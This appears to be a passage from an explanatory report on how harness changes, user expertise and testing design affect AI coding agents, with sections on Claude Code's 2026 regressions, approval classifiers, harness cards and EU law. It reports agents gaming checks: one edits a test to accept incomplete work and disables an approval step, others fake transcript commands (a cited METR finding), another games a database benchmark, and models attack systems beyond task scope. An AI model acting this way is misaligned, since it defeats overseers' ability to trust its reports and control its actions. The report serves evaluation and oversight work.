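The first change was deliberate: on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added reminders that users could raise the setting, but most left it at medium, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The effort setting can alter an agent's behaviour a great deal. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 took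 31.3 actions in Claude Code at low effort and 54.4 at extra high, although that is a bigger difference in effort than Anthropic's change from high to medium.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Users saw the agent forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. This fits Zhang and colleagues' control account, in which the model depends on the harness for its memory.

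The bug had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change was a system prompt instruction to curb Opus 4.7's tendency to write at length. It set limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Barbaste and colleagues found these limits in their March copy of the code, where the limits applied only to versions for Anthropic's own staff. After weeks of internal testing with no decline in its evaluations, Anthropic released the instruction to everyone on 16 April, and coding quality suffered. To find the cause, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations.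 One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic wrote the instruction with Opus 4.7 in mind, but the drop was the same for both models, so on that evaluation the instruction had an average effect and no visible interaction with the model. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on the same day as the instruction, so anyone who switched models that day could not have separated the effects of the two changes.

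Anthropic reports that the API, through which other developers use the models, and the systems that run the models were unaffected, but it does not explicitly rule out a change in the models' parameters. The prompt test is better evidence that the models were not the cause, because it compared the same models with and without the instruction. The reasoning bug would also cause forgetfulness without any change to the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) also concluded that the models were not the cause, but he was commenting on Anthropic's account, so this is not independent confirmation. The three changes are convincing causes, but they may not explain every complaint.

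InfoQ (2026) reports an analysis from outside Anthropic, in which Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had moved from researching the code first towards editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. According to InfoQ, these symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, though the account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims. Session files can show that behaviour has changed, but usually not whether the model or the harness caused the change.

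Outsiders may also mistake a change in the display for a change in behaviour. Replying to a user's detailed analysis on Hacker News, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that one setting hid the model's reasoning from the screen but did not affect the reasoning itself.

An earlier incident shows how hard it is to detect such faults by repeated testing. In another Hacker News thread, about a public tracker that tested Claude Code every day, a member of the Claude Code team reported that a fault had entered the harness on 26 January 2026 and was rolled back two days later. One of SWE-bench's creators objected that the tracker seemed to run only 50 tasks once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times. With 50 tasks, chance alone can give a day's score a standard deviation of up to 7 points, enough to hide a drop of 3 points.

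*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of a coding harness while keeping the model fixed, a control that these incidents lack. The later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls without a matching gain in quality. The paper also notes that practitioners regularly report declines after harness updates and blame the model. Like other tests with a single model, it cannot show whether the harness's effects depend on the model.

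### Who approves the agent's actions

A developer can also change who or what checks the agent's actions. Claude Code used to ask the user before each action by default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most paid plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In the earlier formula for harm, this mainly lowers the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds.

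According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests they examine a whole plan more carefully than one command in a long series.

Anthropic also had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the software replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers became less careful over time, rejecting about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

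The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. The comparison also includes only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, the gap is large enough to cast serious doubt on whether a person's approval is a reliable safeguard.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

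People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to check fewer actions in advance and step in more often when something looks wrong. But people who stay for hundreds of sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

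The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because it rose steadily, without jumps when new models came out, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. Users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product could all have contributed. The inference is reasonable, but better models could also have produced a steady rise if users switched to them gradually. The median turn hardly changed, at about 45 seconds.

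### How much depends on the user

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and judged who had made each decision, how well the user understood the task and whether the session succeeded. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

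Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not skill at programming. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert when directing a Python script that checks accounts. The strictest measure, verified success, requires firm evidence such as passing tests or saved code changes. Novices reached it in 15% of sessions, while users at intermediate level or above reached it in 28% to 33%. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and user occupation (software or other).

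Experts also did much better than novices in sessions with clear signs of trouble, reaching verified success 15% of the time compared with 4%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A user's profession mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

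The gap between novices and more knowledgeable users is at least 13 points, about the same size as the median gap between a model's best and worst harness on Terminal-Bench. The comparison is loose, because the Terminal-Bench gap comes from automatic tests and the user gap comes from Claude's reading of transcripts. Still, it suggests that a benchmark without users leaves out something that may matter as much as the harness.

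However, the effect of expertise is probably smaller than it looks. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user whose session went smoothly may have seemed more expert. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user, which also depends on how well Claude performed. The comparison of success rates did not control for the model or the effort setting, so experts may have chosen better models or settings.

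A typical expert's prompt led Claude to take about 12 actions and a novice's about five, a difference of 140%. When Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, the difference fell to roughly 40%, with each of the four steps from novice to expert adding about 9%.

### Faults that tests and users can miss

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) gives two reasons why software can pass its tests and still disappoint the people who use it. The written requirements may leave out something people want, or the test conditions may differ from real ones. (The paper calls the second problem the "model gap", where "model" means a model of the environment, not a language model.) In one example with both problems, an agent had to speed up a simple database and made it six times faster by regenerating the test's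 predictable values instead of storing them. There was no written requirement that the database store whatever users gave it, and real users' values would not have been predictable.

Two of Claude Code's problems in the spring were hard to catch in testing. When Anthropic lowered the default effort, its tests correctly measured the loss of intelligence but could not measure how much users would mind. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, which are common in real work but easy to leave out of a test.

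Anthropic found both problems only because users complained. It could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the faults possible to find. Users who blame their own instructions or stop using the product do not send such reports. Some failures appear only later, and Anthropic cannot observe whether people keep or discard the code after a session. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code usage records with GitHub data, which could help with this, but the dataset is private, so other researchers cannot easily check the results.

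Anthropic knows much less about agents that other companies build on its models. It examined almost a million tool calls made through its API, and 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. But Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so if another company's harness started discarding the model's earlier reasoning, as Claude Code did, Anthropic would probably see only ordinary requests.

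## How agents should be tested and reported

When Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026, users could see how it behaved but not which part had changed. Readers of a benchmark score have much the same problem if the developer names only the model. Researchers have responded with new test designs, disclosure forms and measures of reliability. Which of these a developer needs depends on what the developer wants to find out.

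### Matching the test to the question

| Question | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is stronger? | Every model in one specified harness, or in several | One harness may suit some models better |
| How capable could a model be in skilled hands? | A search for the strongest harness | A poor search underestimates the model |
| How will this product behave? | The product exactly as customers will use it | An update can make the result out of date |

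The simplest way to compare models is a locked-harness test, which runs every model in the same harness. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data science tasks, uses the coding harness Kilo Code because it is reliable under time limits and already used with many models. This makes a very bad match between model and harness less likely, but Kilo Code may still suit some models better than others. The test can therefore show little beyond which models do better in Kilo Code.

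Ranking models in general takes several harnesses, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* offers a way to work out how many. With many tasks and *n* harnesses, the reliability of the ranking is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha)}{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha) + \mathrm{Var}(\gamma)/n}$$

where α is again the model effect and γ the interaction. Each extra harness dilutes the advantage that any one of them gives to a particular model. The paper's estimates imply that a single harness is enough for a reliability of 0.75 on CORE-Bench Hard, while Online Mind2Web would need about 17. The second figure is very uncertain, and three might be enough.

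A factorial test also measures the interaction. The smallest version that Zhang and colleagues accept has two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment, grading program, model settings and stopping rules throughout. The harnesses must differ in something likely to matter, such as whether they check the model's work. The interaction is then the difference between the two models' gains:

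$$(A_2 - A_1) - (B_2 - B_1)$$

In the earlier invented example, model A rose from 50 to 70 and model B from 60 to 62, so the interaction is 20 − 2 = 18 points. But with 100 tasks per pairing, its standard error could be almost 10 points, so even an interaction this large might be due to chance. Using the same tasks for every pairing usually reduces the error. A 2 × 2 test can check for a large interaction with only four pairings, but two harnesses are too few to show how much harnesses vary in general.

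Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing the variances across harnesses and across models, their ratio, the number of ranking reversals, and a statistic called partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{interaction}}}{SS_{\text{interaction}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

*SS* stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation. The statistic compares the variation due to the pairing with the variation that nothing in the test explains. It is easy to misread because its value depends on which data are used. For Zhang and colleagues' own 3 × 3 grid, it is about 0.92 when calculated from each run's total score, but less than 0.001 when calculated from the results of individual tasks, which vary far more. Researchers who publish the statistic need to state which data they used.

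Other designs try to find out which part of the harness helps. *AI Harness Engineering* (2026) proposes testing one model with four harnesses, each after the first adding one kind of support to the one before: first tools, then context and memory, then checks and records. The paper claims that this separates the contribution of each kind, but it does so only for that order, because the value of adding checks may depend on the memory already in place. The parts of Lin and colleagues' harness overlapped in this way.

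For the second question, researchers should give each model the best harness they can find. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra two scores. The one from the Standard harness is useful for comparing models, but the much higher one with OpenAI's adapter better shows what the model can do. Even that kind of score is only a minimum, because someone may later find a better harness. Researchers also need to report how much effort they put into each model and measure the final score on new tasks, since harnesses tuned on a benchmark's own tasks often improve results little on other tasks.

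A test of a product can be small. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) uses eight prompts to test an agent that helps people detect faults. The prompts are in non-technical language, as a user with little knowledge of the subject might write them. The researchers removed parts of the harness, then gave the agent inconsistent information, then replaced the model, and ran each combination of prompt and configuration ten times. This shows the owner which parts the agent needs with its current model, but not whether a new model would need different parts, because the test changes only one thing at a time.

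The question also affects which failures should count. *MultiVerse* (2026) compares a bare harness with four that people use, giving the model the same tools and the same number of calls. It reruns an attempt if the model provider, the container or the grader fails temporarily, but counts malformed calls, refusals and exhausted budgets as failures. That is fair for comparing harnesses, but an airline testing its own product should probably count the provider's outages too, because its customers will experience them.

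### What a harness card contains

Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark submission to include a Harness Card, a short form that describes the harness in seven layers. Here is one for a fictional airline's booking agent. The last three rows are additions to their form.

| Layer | Entry for the booking agent |
|---|---|
| Execution | Runs on the airline's servers with no web access; 30 actions and 10 minutes per conversation |
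| Tool | 13 tools with JSON schemas; the model sees every error message |
| Context | Full policy, tool schemas and whole conversation; no memory between customers |
| Scheduling | One reply or call at a time; no automatic retries; staff take over after three failed payments |
| Observability | Logs of all messages, calls, results and database changes |
| Verification | Code checks payment IDs and who owns a booking; only the prompt contains the basic economy rule |
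| Governance | Reading is automatic; the prompt requires a customer's yes before a change; staff approve refunds over $500 |
| *Model* | Exact version and reasoning setting |
| *Evaluation* | 200 tasks, eight attempts each; 74% on a single attempt, 48% on all eight |
| *Cost* | $0.31 and 90 seconds per conversation |

The verification row is probably the most useful, because a buyer can see from it that the agent could change a basic economy flight if the model didn't follow its instructions. An entry such as "enforces airline policy" would have hidden this.

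*Harness Engineering for Language Agents* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the rival HarnessCard, which has eight required fields: the model, the instructions and rules, how the run proceeds, the available actions, the arrangement of agents, the sources of feedback, the permissions and records, and the evaluation. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' seven layers, it covers the model version and the number of runs. Both are essential, since a model can change under the same name and the score from a single run can be several points off. The evaluation field should also name the grader, because Gringras found that scoring refusals by keyword instead of with a language model would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

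HarnessCard's weakness is that it puts permissions and sandboxing in the same field. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* separates them because they can fail independently. An agent can delete a customer's work inside a secure sandbox, and an approval rule can't contain a program that has already escaped the sandbox.

Neither form gives enough detail for someone to reproduce a result. Zhang and colleagues' example card describes one harness's tool errors only as "structured errors", while their full specification takes 25 rows and lists which errors the harness retries and how often. They expect readers to compare two cards and work out whether the model, the harness or the pairing caused a difference in scores. Cards can rule out some explanations, but two real harnesses usually differ in most layers, and only an experiment can separate the effects of those layers.

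A card can also be wrong, as OpenCode's description of its editing tool was. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) therefore tests a harness's properties by running it. In one test, the author killed the harness four seconds into a 30-second command, then resumed the session to see whether it recovered. The same author wrote the 30-item checklist, built the harness and scored it without a second rater, so a buyer would want someone else to run the tests.

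### Reliability and cost

A success rate does not tell an airline whether its agent fails on the same few requests every day or at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve further measures, in four groups:

| Group | What it covers | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, steps and resource use stay the same | Repeat each task five times |
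| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, new data formats and reworded requests | Compare scores with and without the disturbance |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Ask for its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the result is | A language model reads the full record |

For *T* tasks, with a success rate of *p*<sub>t</sub> on task *t*, the consistency of outcomes is

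$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

A task on which the agent succeeds in three of five attempts contributes (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 to the consistency measure. A task on which all five attempts succeed or all five fail contributes 1. An agent that always fails therefore scores as perfectly consistent, and the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

Each violation has a severity from 0.25 (minor) to 1 (serious), and the safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. But the safety score is also an average, and that agent would still score 0.99 on it. Developers should therefore also publish the number of serious violations and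 what happened in each.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Agents usually handled faulty tools, but rewording a request could still change the outcome. They used only one harness for each benchmark and acknowledge that another could give very different results. For example, an agent should handle faults better if its harness automatically retries failed calls, even if the model is the same. The results therefore reflect the model and harness together, although the charts list them by model.

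How reliable an agent must be also depends on who checks its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews everything it does, but it would be a poor choice for handling refunds without supervision. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into normal use. They don't propose specific scores, which would have to depend on how serious a mistake would be.

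Reports should give cost alongside these scores, because a small gain in accuracy can be very expensive. Jarmak recommends choosing configurations on accuracy and cost together, which means discarding any that another beats on both. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra cost about $8 per solved task in Pi and $38 in DeepSeek Harness, so Pi is the better choice there.

Developers should report tokens and time as well as money, because the three don't always change together. In Zhang and colleagues' coding test, Kimi K2.6 used 21% fewer tokens in the full harness than in the minimal one but cost 39% more. One possible reason is that providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which makes a harness cheaper to run if it keeps adding to the same history.

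### Objections to fuller testing and disclosure

Testing every pairing takes more runs, and some developers can't afford them. Zhang and colleagues' 3 × 3 grid cost $215.79 for 1,800 attempts, or about 12 cents each. Harder tasks cost far more. At GPT-6 Astra's costs in Li and colleagues' test, running a 3 × 3 grid once over Terminal-Bench 4 would cost between $2,600 and $11,300.

Researchers can save a lot of money by choosing tasks better. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks, rather than one, raises the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. Using about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. This helps people who want to compare models generally, but it does little for an airline, which needs many tasks like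 its own.

Companies may also regard their harnesses as trade secrets, in which case He and colleagues suggest that they describe them in more general terms and list what they have left out. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* would let companies keep source code and prompts private, provided that authorised inspectors could see them. The paper compares this with the software "bill of materials", a list of a program's components, which has made supply chains easier to audit without complete openness.

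The compromise is reasonable, but it hides things that matter. One sentence in Claude Code's prompt lowered coding quality, and a public card without the prompt would not have revealed it. Companies could at least publish a hash, a short code calculated from the prompt that changes whenever the prompt does. Outsiders would then know when the prompt had changed, but not how. The paper's authors expect pressure for disclosure to come mainly from leaderboards and large buyers that make it a condition of entry or purchase.

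Disclosure doesn't stop a company from trying many harnesses and publishing only the best result. Suppose it tries ten that are equally good, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 3 points. The best score will be almost 5 points too high on average, even if the harness's card is completely accurate. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem open. Companies can partly solve it by reporting how many harnesses they tried and testing the best one again on new tasks. Independent groups can also run the models in a harness that no vendor chose.

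Some people object that separating the model from the harness is artificial, because customers only ever use the two together. Zhang and colleagues agree that this is true of products but argue that anyone who reads a score as a ranking of models needs to know the model's contribution. A company buying a finished booking agent can ignore the split and test the agent as a whole, but one that plans to build its own harness needs to separate the two, because a model's fit with somebody else's harness may be of no use to it.

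### When to repeat a safety test

A safety test of a model alone can make a product seem more or less dangerous than it is. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, OpenAI tested how readily its models would attack computer systems outside the scope of a task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks could fall by more than 100-fold when a model ran in a production harness with its system prompt instead of the research setup. The research result could therefore overstate the risk of OpenAI's product, and the production result could understate the risk of another company's product that uses the same model with fewer safeguards. The figure comes from a single OpenAI evaluation, so it doesn't show how much harnesses usually help.

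The same paper proposes a rule for recording changes that could also determine when to test again. A change is material if it affects the model, any of the harness's eight components, or the ability to keep records of changes and undo them. This covers a new tool, a wider permission and an edited prompt. It probably also covers most routine updates, so repeating every test each time would be impractical. The earlier formula for harm, the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds, suggests where to concentrate:

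- After adding a tool, developers should test each harmful action that it makes possible, including in combination with existing tools. A refund tool is more dangerous if the agent can also change the customer's bank details.
- After widening a permission, they should rerun the cases that the old limit blocked, because attempts that used to be harmless may now succeed.
- After changing the prompt, they need a broad set of tests, because new wording can affect how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. Anthropic found the damage from its word limits only after it had widened its evaluations.
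- After changing the model, they should repeat everything.

Several small changes can be dangerous together. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* gives the example of an agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. To catch this, the paper calls for a record of the configuration at the start and end of each run and of every material change in between, stored where the agent can't alter it. That record may not be enough, so someone also has to compare it with what the system really did. A METR investigation of a July 2026 incident, cited in the paper, found that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so that some recorded commands differed from the ones that ran.

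Jarmak recommends giving an agent more authority over one kind of action at a time. A good record of cancelling bookings is not evidence that an agent can be trusted with refunds.

The size of a test limits what a result with no failures can show. If an agent causes no harm in 300 independent test conversations, its true rate of harm could still be about 1%. For an airline with 10,000 conversations a day, that would mean 100 harmful ones daily. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test conversations without harm. For rare but serious harms, blocking the action in code is therefore usually better than relying on testing.

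### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and the systems built on them. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. This must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Under Recital 114, these duties apply whether a company offers the model alone or inside a product.

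The Act also has rules for high-risk systems. Once these take effect, Article 11 and Annex IV will require documentation of how a system's parts fit together, how the developer tested them and which changes it has planned. Article 12 will require automatic logs. The high-risk categories cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an airline's booking agent would probably fall outside them. It would still have to follow the transparency rules, which the European Commission says apply to agents that interact with people.

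The division is not absolute, because the harness can affect how regulators classify a model. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it counts as a systemic risk. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it also warns that scaffolding could lead some models below the state of the art to pose such risks.

Article 55 does not specify how hard a developer must try to bring out a model's full capability. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, gives more detail. Under its appendix on evaluation, developers should use state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model, which can include adapting the harness and tools. The testing should match both what relevant malicious users could achieve and how the developer expects people to use the model, for example by giving it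 equivalent tools. Developers following the Code would therefore search for the strongest harness and also test in realistic conditions, so a locked test in a minimal harness would not be enough.

But the model's developer can't test every harness its customers will build. Even if the developer follows the code in full and the airline meets its own duties, no one may have tested this model with the airline's tools, prompt and permissions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* finds no law that requires a common record of the harness. For now, the airline would have to test that combination itself or require the test in its contract with its supplier.
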